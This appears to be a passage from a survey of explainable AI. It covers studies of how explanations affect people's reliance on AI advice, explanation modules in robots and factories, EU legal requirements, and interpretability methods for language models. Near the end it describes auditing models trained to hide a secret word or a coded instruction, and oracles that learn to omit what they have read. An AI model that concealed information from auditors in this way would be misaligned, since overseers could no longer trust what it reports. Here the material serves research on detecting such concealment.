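### When following the explanation costs too much

In the apartment experiment, people could have ignored the model's calculation and looked at the apartment. An operator who works alongside a machine has less time, and attending to an explanation takes time away from the work.

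Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2021) studied this trade-off in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*. People built a house in the video game Minecraft with a robot's help. Depending on the condition, they received no explanation, a description of what the robot was doing, or a decision tree that showed its policy. An earlier experiment in the paper found that explanations improved people's awareness of what the robot was doing.

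In the building task, the effect of explanations depended on experience. Novices benefited from knowing more about the robot, but too much information could overload them. Experts already knew how to build efficiently, and they performed worse with explanations than without. The decision tree described the robot's policy faithfully, so the loss came from the time spent reading it while working. The same tree could still be useful to an expert before or after a shift.

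Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, showed that correct rules can also make people worse at a task they are trying to learn. They disguised noughts and crosses as a game about capturing islands and resources. A program called MIPlain learned rules for winning the game, then taught people its strategy in words and pictures. The researchers measured how well people chose between moves in positions they had not seen.

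In terms of noughts and crosses, call two of a player's marks with an empty third square in the same line a pair. MIPlain's rule for winning in two moves is short: make a move that gives you two pairs and leaves your opponent with none. The opponent can block only one of them. The rule for winning in three moves is harder to use:

1. Make a move that gives you exactly one pair.
2. Check that your opponent's reply blocks it, leaving you with no pairs.
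3. Check that you can then make a move that satisfies the two-move rule.

Ai and colleagues propose that a rule helps people only if it falls within a "cognitive window", which limits both how complex the rule is and how much a person must keep in mind to apply it. For example, a player may have to imagine three moves before making one. Compared with people who taught themselves, those given rules inside the window learned significantly better, and those given rules outside it did significantly worse.

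When a readable policy is written as a tree, the number of nodes measures its length but not how many intermediate results a person has to remember while using it, so a developer could make a rule harder to apply by shortening it. Ai and colleagues gave their program the concept of a pair because it saves people from searching ahead, even though it adds another idea to learn.

### Deciding first, and the cost of checking

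Some designs do reduce overreliance. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tried to stop people from accepting advice without thinking. In their experiment, 199 people chose which ingredient to replace in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates. Some saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to make a choice before they saw the suggestion, wait for it to appear, or click to request it.

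These three designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the explanation at once, but didn't eliminate it. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition.

Later results on need for cognition are less clear. Cau (2025) had 288 people accept or reject eight loan requests with different kinds of AI help and found no significant difference in accuracy between people with low and high need for cognition. Counterfactual explanations improved accuracy, while scores for each feature of the application did not, even though people found the counterfactuals harder to understand. Choosing the explanations that users found easier would therefore have meant choosing the less effective kind in this study.

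In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's advice against what they could gain. They tested this in five studies with 731 people. In most of the studies, participants had to find the way out of a maze with an AI's advice. When the mazes were small, people could solve them without help, and explanations made little difference to overreliance, meaning how often people followed wrong advice. When the mazes were large, solving them took much longer than checking a route the AI had marked, and explanations reduced overreliance. People also relied less on wrong advice when a correct answer earned them more money.

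The warehouse supervisor faces a similar choice. If one recommended detour in 20 is wrong and wastes ten minutes, she loses an average of 30 seconds each time she accepts a recommendation. Running the policy in a simulator for five minutes would take far longer than the time it saved, so she sensibly doesn't do it. If the explanation is "daylight on the floor" and she can see the aisle on her screen, she can check it in five seconds, which is worth doing. A saliency map with a bright patch on the floor may save her no time, because she still has to find out what the patch means.

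This account also suggests why Bansal and colleagues saw no benefit. Highlighting the words that led the AI to call a review positive doesn't make that answer easier to check, because people still have to read the review. The account doesn't explain the apartment experiment as well, since the three bathrooms were in plain view and people failed to notice that they had anything to check.

It also helps to reconcile these results with Turek's lesson that explanations are most useful when the AI is wrong. People searching for faults look for strange explanations, while someone who wants an answer may notice only that an explanation was given.

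### Doctors, radiologists and fraud analysts

Most of these participants were students or online workers, who had no training in the task and little to lose from a mistake. Professionals might do better, because they know when an explanation makes no sense.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this on 457 hospital clinicians from 13 US states in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some of the AI predictions they saw came from a standard model, and others came from deliberately biased models, such as one that treated old age as a sign of pneumonia. Half of the clinicians also saw heat maps of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model.

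| Help from the AI | Accuracy compared with no AI (73.0%) |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 points |

The heat maps for the biased models highlighted areas unrelated to the disease, so clinicians had a fair chance of spotting the fault. Yet showing the maps recovered only about two of the 11 points lost, which was not statistically significant. On this evidence, professional training doesn't protect people from a bad model, and saliency maps help little. However, the clinicians were answering an online survey and might have been more careful with a patient in front of them.

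In another medical study from DARPA's programme, an AI detected collapsed lungs and a module explained its answers by showing similar X-rays from the AI's training data. Turek reports that radiologists could predict the AI's answer better than they could identify the condition. They had formed a good mental model of the AI, but the result doesn't show that they diagnosed patients any better with its help.

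Such studies are hard to run in a workplace. Researchers who worked with fraud analysts wrote on AIhub that the analysts had to take time from their normal jobs to participate. The same researchers used substitute tasks and participants when they studied how to match scientific papers with reviewers. Explanations made these participants more confident, and most believed the highlighted text was helpful.

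Like the experiments on online workers, the clinical results show that an explanation alone does not reliably protect people from wrong advice. They apply less well to control rooms and cockpits, where operators supervise a continuous process, often know the equipment very well, and may have only seconds to respond. Paleja and colleagues' game comes closer to those conditions, and the players who did worse with explanations were the experts.

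### Why the measures disagree

Satisfaction depends on how an explanation feels to the reader, and *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) warns that people sometimes overestimate how well they understand complex causal systems. A higher trust rating is better only if the system deserves the trust. Asking people to predict what the system will do is a more objective test, but they can predict correctly for the wrong reason, or know what it will do without knowing whether it should. Task performance is closest to what an employer wants, but it also depends on the person's skill, the time available and how often the AI is right.

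Even for a single person and a single robot, these measures can point in different directions. Suppose one module tells the warehouse supervisor that the robot turns off for pallets, which is false, and another tells her that it turns off for daylight, which is true. The results might look like this:

| Measure | "It avoids pallets" | "It avoids daylight" |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | High, because it makes sense | Low, because it sounds absurd |
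| Trust in the robot | Rises | Falls |
| Correct predictions in 1,000 logged approaches | 980 | 1,000 |
| Correct predictions when there is a pallet and the door is shut | 0 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Action when a pallet is left out overnight | Lets the robot run | Stops the robot |

The false explanation scores higher on satisfaction and trust. A prediction test with 20 ordinary approaches would probably show no difference between the two explanations, because they would give different predictions for only 0.4 of the 20 on average.

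## Building the module into working systems, from 2017

Experimenters can prepare their explanations in advance, but a module in a working warehouse has to produce them while the robots are moving. It can use only the data that the rest of the software provides, and engineers may replace the policy it explains within a month. How well it works under these conditions depends largely on how the engineers connect it to the learning engine.

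### Three layouts

In the simplest layout, the module receives only the learning engine's inputs and outputs. In *User-intuitive Explanations for Increasing the Transparency of Autonomous Agents*, Stramandinoli, Israelsen and colleagues favour this layout for software that detects aircraft in satellite images for a human analyst to confirm. The detection algorithms may come from several vendors, may be proprietary and will keep changing. An explainer that needs only their inputs and outputs can stay separate from them, which reduces maintenance.

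Their prototype trains a second network to imitate the detector. They can inspect this second network, so they can apply GradCAM, the saliency method that passed the randomisation checks. The resulting map shows which parts of the image the second network relies on, so it explains the detector only if the detector relies on the same parts.

The second layout also gives the module activations, logs or other information from inside the system. *Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence Architecture for Industry 5.0 Applications* (Rožanec, Novalija and colleagues, 2022) describes such a layout for factories. A forecasting module sends the explanation module its forecasts and information about the forecasting model. The explanation module chooses the vocabulary, level of detail and type of explanation to suit the user, and withholds anything the user isn't allowed to see. It also passes its output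 to another module that recommends decisions, so a false explanation could affect the recommendation as well as the user's opinion of it.

An explainer can contain much knowledge about the subject but little about the learning engine. *A Boxology of Design Patterns for Hybrid Learning and Reasoning Systems* (van Harmelen and ten Teije, 2019) catalogues ways of combining learning with logical reasoning and checks them against more than 50 papers. In one design, a reasoning program uses background knowledge to reconstruct an explanation for the learner's results. In another, it inspects how the learner behaves. As with REX in the 1990s, the first design may produce a sensible explanation that includes steps the learner never took.

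The third layout sends all of the system's information through one unit, which makes the main decisions and keeps the records.

| Layout | What the module receives | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | The camera image and the chosen action | Works with any supplier's model | Can't show the steps in between |
| Activations and logs | The above, plus internal numbers and saved events | Can explain intermediate steps | Engineers may have to adapt it to each new model |
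| Everything through one unit | All of the robot's information | Has the full basis for each main decision | Engineers have to design the whole robot around it |

### A rover in a nuclear waste store

Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell worked out an example of the third layout in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, which they wrote in 2022 and posted in 2026. In their example, a wheeled rover patrols a store of steel drums containing low-level radioactive waste. It takes a radiation reading at each waypoint to check the drums, keeps a set distance from them, and avoids areas of high radiation if it can.

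The central unit consists of an agent and an explainer. The agent uses its goals and beliefs to choose among plans that engineers wrote beforehand. Its beliefs are logical statements that it derives from sensor data. The explainer stores the sensor data, the beliefs, and each plan the agent chose, along with the reason for the choice. Other components may exchange data directly to avoid a bottleneck, as long as the central unit receives the same data at the same time.

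Suppose the rover is on its way from waypoint A to waypoint B when it turns and goes to waypoint C. The operator asks why it went to C instead of B. The explainer can answer from its records:

1. Sensor data arrived, and the agent interpreted it as an obstacle between A and B.
2. The rover must not collide with obstacles, so the agent abandoned the plan for B.
3. The agent chose the plan for C.

The explainer can also show the camera image, so that the operator can check whether there really was an obstacle.

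A nuclear inspector asks why the rover can't go to waypoint X. The rover has never tried, so there is no record to consult. The explainer gives the agent the instruction "go to X" as a dry run, and the agent evaluates it without moving the rover. The plan fails because the map places X closer to a drum than the rover is allowed to go, and the explainer reports this as the reason. Dry runs require engineers to modify the agent so that the explainer can start the agent's reasoning. Inspectors could then test every safety rule in simulation before anyone connects the agent to a robot.

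A dry run covers one instruction in one situation, but software can also prove general properties of the agent's decisions, as a solver did for VIPER's trees. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell point to an existing tool that exhaustively checks the same code the agent will run.

This works because the design uses machine learning only for lower-level functions, such as classifying camera images. The explanations of the main decisions are therefore faithful in the way that MYCIN's were, but they don't explain how the agent came to its beliefs. If the image classifier mistook daylight for an obstacle, the explainer could only report that the agent believed there was an obstacle. The dry run has a similar limit. If someone has moved a drum since the map was made, the agent may accept a waypoint that is too close to it.

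The paper leaves building the system to future work, so there are no results on how fast the explainer would answer, how much it would have to store, or whether operators would find it useful. The warehouse firm also could not adopt the design just by rerouting its robots' data. The robot's network chooses the detours itself, so sending all its numbers through one unit would produce a complete but unreadable record. Engineers would have to write plans for choosing a route and use the network only to recognise what is in the aisle.

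### A dashboard on a factory floor

The modules people have built are usually much more modest. *Automatic generation of insights from workers' actions in industrial workflows* (de Arriba-Pérez, García-Méndez and colleagues, 2024) describes one added to a workstation where a camera inspects parts on a conveyor belt and a robot arm removes the faulty ones. A worker feeds in parts until seven have passed or twelve attempts have been made. The system's learning engine classifies the worker as expert or inexpert, and a dashboard shows managers and workers an explanation of the result.

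To produce an explanation, LIME ranks the measurements that counted most towards the classification, and text templates turn its output into sentences. One published explanation gives 78% confidence that the time a part took to leave the belt indicates an expert. MYCIN used similar templates to translate its own rules, but these translate the weights of LIME's surrogate model.

The team collected 30 sessions from five workers, three of them experts, over one week. A random forest classified 28 of the 30 sessions correctly (93%). Two other classifiers got one more session right, but the team chose the random forest because they considered it easier to interpret. They tested it by dividing the data into ten parts and holding out each part in turn. With only five workers, the same people must have appeared in both the training and the test data, so the classifier may have learned to recognise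 individuals rather than expertise.

LIME's top-ranked measurement was the number of parts a worker placed in a temporary buffer before feeding them into the machine. The team concluded that experts kept the buffer full so they could feed the machine quickly, a habit the written instructions did not mention.

The team's own correlations are hard to reconcile with that explanation, though. Expert sessions were shorter, with a correlation of −0.91 between expertise and session length. The correlation for parts placed in the buffer was −0.99, and the matching sign suggests that experts put fewer parts there. The ranking identified a measurement that mattered, but people had to supply the explanation. The firm could test whether the habit helps by timing new workers with and without a full buffer.

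### Several components and one question

The dashboard explains a single classifier. In the warehouse, a scheduler assigns the aisle and the policy steers, so at least two programs affect a robot's route. A worker who asks why her bin is late doesn't know which program caused the delay.

Winikoff, in *Towards Engineering Explainable Autonomous Systems*, describes how explanations have to pass from one component to another. In his example, a self-driving car has hit a pedestrian, and an investigator asks why it didn't stop. Three components were involved:

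1. The sensing and control component detected an obstacle but didn't brake hard, because another car was close behind. It passed the problem on.
2. The component with rules for common situations decided against changing lanes and passed the problem on again.
3. The planner, which handles unusual situations, decided that slowing a little and hitting the obstacle was the least bad option.

The planner was supposed to prioritise pedestrians, but the sensing component had not recognised the obstacle as a person, because the packages she was carrying partly hid her. The planner's explanation would be correct but omit the cause of the collision.

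Winikoff proposes giving each component its own explainer and record store, with a single interface for them all. Answers must be divided into parts, so that the investigator can select "I could not perform an alternative manoeuvre" and ask why. They must also include links, so that a question about the planner's belief goes to the component that supplied that belief. The interface can find the right explainer if the system tags every action with the component that chose it, or it can send the question to every explainer.

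Questions about actions that never happened are harder to route to the right component, because there is no action to tag. To answer "Why didn't you brake?", the module must identify which component could have chosen to brake. Either the records must include the options each component rejected, or the explainer must be able to rerun the component to find what would have changed its choice.

Winikoff presents this as a research agenda. Love and colleagues' add-on for a household robot shows that such a design can work, but that robot's components produced fairly clear event messages, and a chain of neural networks might not.

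### Four ways to fail in service

A module that passes every laboratory test can still give useless or false answers in a working system. One reason is delay. Suppose the robot's network needs 10 milliseconds to process an image, and LIME runs it on 1,000 altered copies, one after another. The explanation takes ten seconds, and at 1.5 metres per second the robot travels 15 metres in that time. A supervisor who wonders about a detour can wait that long, but one who has to decide whether to stop the robot cannot. For urgent cases, a module needs something it can retrieve at once, such as the agent's current plan or a warning engineers wrote beforehand.

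An update to the learning engine can make a true explanation false. Suppose the module has a surrogate with the correct rule, "turns off if there is daylight on the floor". The engineers then retrain the policy to respond to pallets and ignore daylight. The old rule and the new policy disagree in only 20 of the 1,000 logged approaches, so the surrogate's fidelity falls from 100% to 98%, which would not trigger an alarm set at 95%. The engineers should refit the surrogate with every release and test it on the cases that the release was meant to change.

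LIME avoids this problem because it fits a new surrogate for every question. But it needs the old version of the policy to explain a detour made before the update.

Missing records are a third cause of failure, because engineers have to choose in advance what to save. A robot saving ten 200-kilobyte images a second would produce about 58 gigabytes in an eight-hour shift, and fifty robots would produce nearly three terabytes. The firm might save images only when a robot leaves its planned route. It would then have images of every detour, but none from the night when the dock door was shut and the robot drove straight at a pallet, because the robot never left its route.

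Someone may also alter the records after an accident. Winikoff suggests encryption or a separate hardware recorder to prevent this. Neither measure would show that the explainer had misinterpreted an authentic record.

Too much detail can be as harmful as too little. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell warn that a long explanation could delay an operator's decision at a critical moment, and they would shorten it in an emergency. They cite two studies, of 30 and 38 people, in which participants often preferred explanations that gave the goal of an action. The researchers in the larger study thought participants might have liked those explanations simply because they were longer. Operators may therefore ask for more detail than they can use.

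### Before approval, in operation and after an incident

How much detail an explanation should give depends on when someone asks for it. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes several uses of explanation in aircraft, trains and cars. The group included engineers from Airbus, Renault, Thales and the French railway SNCF, and considered only systems that finish learning from labelled examples before they enter service.

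An accurate explanation could give the authority confidence in the design before approval. Delseny and colleagues caution that nobody can guarantee that an explanation of a learned model is accurate, and that the field still lacks concrete methods for showing that it is. An authority could still use a readable surrogate of the warehouse robot's policy to choose trials, and then base its decision on what the robot does in them.

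In operation, the system may hand over control when it detects a situation unlike those in its training data. The operator then has to understand the situation, the reason for the handover, the problem that remains and the actions she can take. Delseny and colleagues think she does not need to understand the model's internal logic at this point, and that trying to do so could even be counterproductive because she may have to react quickly.

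Other operators supervise all the time and overrule the system when they disagree. A doctor reviewing a diagnosis has time to ask why the system preferred it to the alternatives, but a driver has to see immediately what the car has decided and which object on the road led to the decision. Delseny and colleagues suggest displaying the detected threats and the car's intended path over the driver's view of the road.

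After an incident, a complete explanation matters more than a quick one. Investigators need to find the root cause and establish how far the fault extends, and the extent is difficult to establish when training produced the fault. If the warehouse robot hits a pallet in aisle 7 because its policy ignores pallets in every aisle, investigators could easily blame the poor light in that aisle. The firm would need to discover the wider fault and then show that the repair works in every aisle.

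### Standards for recorders and explanations

*The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017) proposed the oldest of the current requirements. In it, Winfield and Jirotka argued that robots should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder to record sensor data and relevant internal states continuously. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell compare their own central unit to this recorder. A module that saved only detours would not meet the proposal, since the recording has to be continuous. A robot could meet it without an explainer, because investigators would interpret the records.

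IEEE 7001, the voluntary standard behind Winikoff and colleagues' scoresheet, also covers explanations, and sets separate levels of transparency for users and for experts such as accident investigators. If built, the rover could probably reach the users' level for "why?" questions, and its dry runs partly meet the next level, for "what if?" questions. The warehouse module could also answer both kinds of question, but if its answers relied on the false pallet rule, an assessor would have to test them to discover the error.

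### The EU's AI Act

Article 13 of the AI Act requires the provider of an AI system classed as high-risk to make it transparent enough for the organisations that use it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it. Those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when it goes wrong, interpret its output, overrule it, stop it, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.

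Neither article prescribes a method of explanation. An explainability module could supply much of the information that both call for, but it can't stop a robot, so it would not by itself satisfy Article 14. If it led people to accept more wrong outputs, as explanations did in several experiments, it would work against Article 14's purpose.

In July 2026 the EU postponed these duties through a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the first three sections of Chapter III, which include both articles, now apply as follows:

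| Type of high-risk system | Examples | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | Managing workers, assessing credit | 2 December 2027 |
| Products, or their safety components, under the laws in Annex I | Medical devices, lifts | 2 August 2028 |

A system already on the market by the relevant date is covered by the rules only if its design later changes significantly. The delay gives standards bodies time to finish the Act's technical standards. As Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains, the law will presume that a provider who follows the published standards has complied. Until the standards are published, providers have no official measure of whether an explanation is good enough.

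These articles may not apply to the warehouse robot itself. Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) reports that the high-risk rules no longer apply directly to AI in products under the EU's Machinery Regulation, so the robot's maker would probably consult the machinery rules instead. The workstation dashboard, however, evaluates workers, and a firm that used it to manage them would probably be using a high-risk system under Annex III.

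In other products, the module's purpose could determine whether it has a safety function. Under the amended definition in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), an AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Assisting users is not enough by itself. A module that only answers questions would probably not meet this definition, but one that warns an operator to take over might.

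Article 86 lets a person affected by a decision ask for an explanation if an organisation based the decision on the output of most kinds of Annex III system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must clearly explain the system's role in the decision and its main elements.

Suppose a manager refuses a worker a promotion after seeing on the dashboard that she is classified as inexpert. LIME's ranking could help explain the classification, but the manager would also have to explain how much weight he gave it and what else he considered, which no module can show unless he records it.

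The date for Article 86 is less clear. It is in Chapter IX, outside the three sections that the Omnibus postponed, which suggests that it has applied since the Act's general date of 2 August 2026. But the article depends on the definition of a high-risk system, which is in a postponed section. A worker who relied on it before December 2027 could expect a dispute over whether it applied yet.

### The ruling in Dun & Bradstreet Austria

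The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already gives people a right to an explanation of fully automated decisions, in the form of "meaningful information about the logic involved". Delseny and colleagues observed in 2021 that the law did not specify how complete this information had to be. The EU's highest court partly answered that question on 27 February 2025.

According to CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, the case began when a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month. The operator had relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. In the press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union states that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision.

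The company has to explain, in a concise and intelligible form, the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, according to the judgment quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. It does not have to hand over its algorithm. The court also suggests that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. A module could work this out by rerunning the scoring model with, say, a higher income.

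The word "actually" makes the ruling hard to satisfy with a surrogate, which describes a procedure that gives nearly the same scores rather than the one the company applied. A defendant given the explanation that hid the use of race and gender in Lakkaraju and Bastani's bail experiment would have challenged the wrong thing. An additive model would fit the ruling much better, because the company could show the applicant how many points each feature added to the score.

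A company may object that a full explanation would reveal a trade secret. According to CDBF, the company must then be prepared to give the information to the authority or the court, which weighs the interests of both sides. A lender's module would therefore need to give the applicant a short explanation and give a court enough access to the model to check that the explanation is true.

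## Concepts and mechanisms inside language models, from 2023

A court with full access to a language model would still struggle to check an explanation of its output. A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Its activations consist of billions of numbers. Suppose the warehouse firm replaces its scheduling program with a language model that reads messages from staff and assigns each robot an aisle. An inspector who wants to know whether the model has a concept of a blocked aisle might start by looking for a neuron, a single unit in one layer, that responds to blocked aisles.

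She would probably not find one. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, explain that a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons and uses each neuron for many concepts. Researchers call this superposition. Here is how two neurons could hold three concepts:

| Concept in the message | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
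| Spill | 1 | 0 |
| Pallet | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Traffic | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Neuron 1 reacts to all three concepts, so no single label fits it. Later layers can still tell the concepts apart because each has its own direction, as in the probe experiments on image classifiers. This fails when concepts occur together. A message about a spill and a pallet gives activations of 0.5 and 0.87, which lie halfway between the directions for spill and pallet and match each at only half strength. Such overlaps are rare if most concepts are absent from most messages.

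### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that tries to undo this mixing. It rewrites a list of activations x as the strengths f of a much larger number of features, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the activations from those strengths:

f = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_d is the direction that belongs to one feature. The training program adjusts all four sets of parameters to minimise

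‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ).

The left-hand term grows when the rebuilt activations differ from the originals, and the right-hand term grows when many features are active. λ sets the balance between them. Developers limit the length of the columns of W_d because the program could otherwise make every f tiny and every column long.

In the example, if the rows of Wₑ are the three directions in the table, the encoder calculates −0.5, 1 and −0.5 for a message about a pallet, and ReLU turns these into 0, 1 and 0. Two mixed activations have become one active feature out of three. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, split the 512 neurons of a very small language model into more than 4,000 features this way. In 2024 the same group, at the AI company Anthropic, extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model.

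The training text needs no labels, but the resulting features are identified only by number. To name a feature, researchers collect the passages in which it is most active, and a person or another language model writes a label. To check the label, they can have a model use it alone to predict where the feature will be active in new text, then compare the predictions with the real activations. To test whether the network uses the feature, they change the feature's activation. When the Anthropic group held a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its highest normal strength, Claude 3 Sonnet described itself as the bridge.

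### Probes, random networks and second runs

Early in 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that linear probes on a model's raw activations detected harmful intent in users' messages better than probes on sparse autoencoder features. The raw-activation probes, a much simpler method, also did better on kinds of message that were missing from the training data. The team then gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

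But a probe needs labelled examples, so this result only covers concepts that somebody has already thought of. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) reply to it in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. The warehouse firm should train a probe if it wants an alarm for messages about spills. When it wants to find out what its scheduler responds to, it has nothing to label yet, so a sparse autoencoder's list of features is a reasonable place to start.

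*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied sparse autoencoders to language models with random parameters and got features whose labels scored about as well as those from trained models. Guided backpropagation had failed the same randomisation check on images. Even a random network passes on patterns in its input, such as which word came last, and the autoencoder can pick these up. A label that scores well may therefore describe only the text, not anything the model learned. The Golden Gate Bridge experiment is better evidence of what a model learned, because amplifying the feature changed what the model wrote.

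The list of features also depends on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the same data from different random starting points. Autoencoders with 131,000 features, trained on the language model Llama 3 8B, shared only about 30% of their features between runs. An inspector who finds no feature for "blocked aisle" can't conclude that the scheduler lacks the concept, because another run might produce that feature.

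### Attribution graphs

A list of active features doesn't show how one leads to another. For that, Ameisen and colleagues, who also work at Anthropic, build a replacement model, a surrogate that computes with readable features. In each layer of a language model, attention moves information between tokens, and a block of neurons then processes the information at each token. The replacement keeps the attention and swaps the neurons for features. A feature reads the activations at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones:

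ŷˡ = W^(1→l) a¹ + W^(2→l) a² + … + W^(l→l) aˡ.

Here aᵏ contains the strengths of the features at layer k, and ŷˡ is the reconstructed output of the neurons at layer l. The training loss again combines reconstruction error with a penalty for active features.

The largest replacement for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features and predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The researchers had excluded easy prompts, on which the original was more than 80% confident. Even so, 50% is low fidelity for a surrogate, so to explain a particular prompt they add back the replacement's errors at each layer and keep the attention fixed as it was in the original. This correction forces the outputs to match exactly, so the match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

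The graph's nodes are the active features, the tokens, the errors and the possible outputs, and arrows connect them. An arrow's value is the strength of the feature it starts from multiplied by a weight. For example, a feature with strength 2.0 and a weight of 0.3 adds 0.6 to the next feature's input. Because a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, a program keeps only those that affect the output most. This typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes, and the smaller graph explains about a fifth less of the behaviour. People still have to group the hundreds of remaining nodes and work out what they do.

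In one published example, the research model is given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and completes the acronym with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, starting from the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path runs through features that favour the word's first letter in the right position of the acronym, and all three lead to features that favour "DAG". Other features indicate that the text is inside an acronym that already contains the N. The word "National" has hardly any influence in the graph. The researchers suspect that it acts by influencing the model's attention patterns, which the method does not explain.

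They tested such graphs by strengthening or weakening a feature in the original model and checking whether later features and the output changed as the arrows predicted. The results generally agreed with the graphs, with some deviations. In a companion paper on a larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, the group estimated that its graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts it tried, and the published examples are drawn from these successes. Researchers from five organisations have replicated and extended the work, according to Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability tools.

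Even if a graph passes these tests, other explanations may pass them too. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) trained tiny networks on simple logical functions so that they could search exhaustively for explanations. They found many circuits that reproduced a network's behaviour and several interpretations that fitted the same circuit, and causal tests did not single one out. This may matter little to an operator if every candidate predicts the same response to the change she is considering, but it matters more to an investigator who has to establish what actually happened.

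### Activation oracles

Both methods leave their user with features to interpret. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, instead trained a language model to answer questions about another model's activations in plain English. The oracle starts as a copy of the model under study. Its prompt contains the question and some placeholder tokens, and the researchers add the activations v at those places:

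h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖,

where h is the oracle's own activation. The formula scales v to the length of h, so that activations from any layer arrive at a comparable strength.

The oracle learned from about a million examples of three kinds: questions about instructions the model had been given, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests for the words just before or after the point where the activations came from. Training took ten hours on one high-end processor for an 8-billion-parameter model, which is little compute by the standards of the field.

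Because nobody knows everything a model's activations contain, the researchers tested the oracle on models with planted secrets. One set of models had learned to give hints about a word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads activations. When the secret was a coded instruction, the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52%. On three of four auditing tasks, it equalled or beat the best available method, counting methods that only question the model.

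These success rates are low given how fluently the oracle answers. It usually gives an answer even when it has little information, because it was never trained to express doubt. It may also reconstruct the nearby text from the activations and answer from that, as any reader of the text could, without revealing anything about the model's internal processing.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, wrote training questions that were hard to answer from nearby text alone. With this and other changes, the oracle's score on their benchmark rose from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance, but it still often invented details. On the secret-word task, a single answer was right 46.6% of the time. When the researchers took ten answers and accepted a result only if at least eight agreed, they had an answer for 19.4% of the cases, and 94.3% of those were right.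 A module could use the same rule and decline to answer when too few responses agree. Bauer and colleagues concede that in many settings people can learn as much by reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before answering.

An oracle can also learn to leave things out. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained oracles on models that were hiding a word, expecting each to become a specialist on its own model. The opposite happened. These are the results for models that gave hints and had trained on nothing but the word game:

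| Model whose activations the oracle trained on | Hidden words it named |
|---|---|
| The original, with no hidden word | 94% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% |

Probes could still find the word inside the oracle, so the oracle had received the information but failed to include it in its answer. For models that refused to discuss the word, every oracle did worse and the differences between them were smaller. The result complicates the advice to refit a surrogate with every release. Engineers who retrain an oracle on the new version should also plant a few known facts and check that the oracle still reports them.

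### Explanations that rebuild the activations

The questions for an oracle need known answers, which limits what it can learn from. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this by training two copies of the model together. The verbaliser turns an activation h into a few short paragraphs of text z, and the reconstructor turns the text back into an activation. Training minimises the average of

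‖h − reconstructor(z)‖².

If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the text must have carried much of the information. The researchers measure this closeness as the share of variance explained, which is 0 for always guessing the average activation and 1 for a perfect copy. Their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

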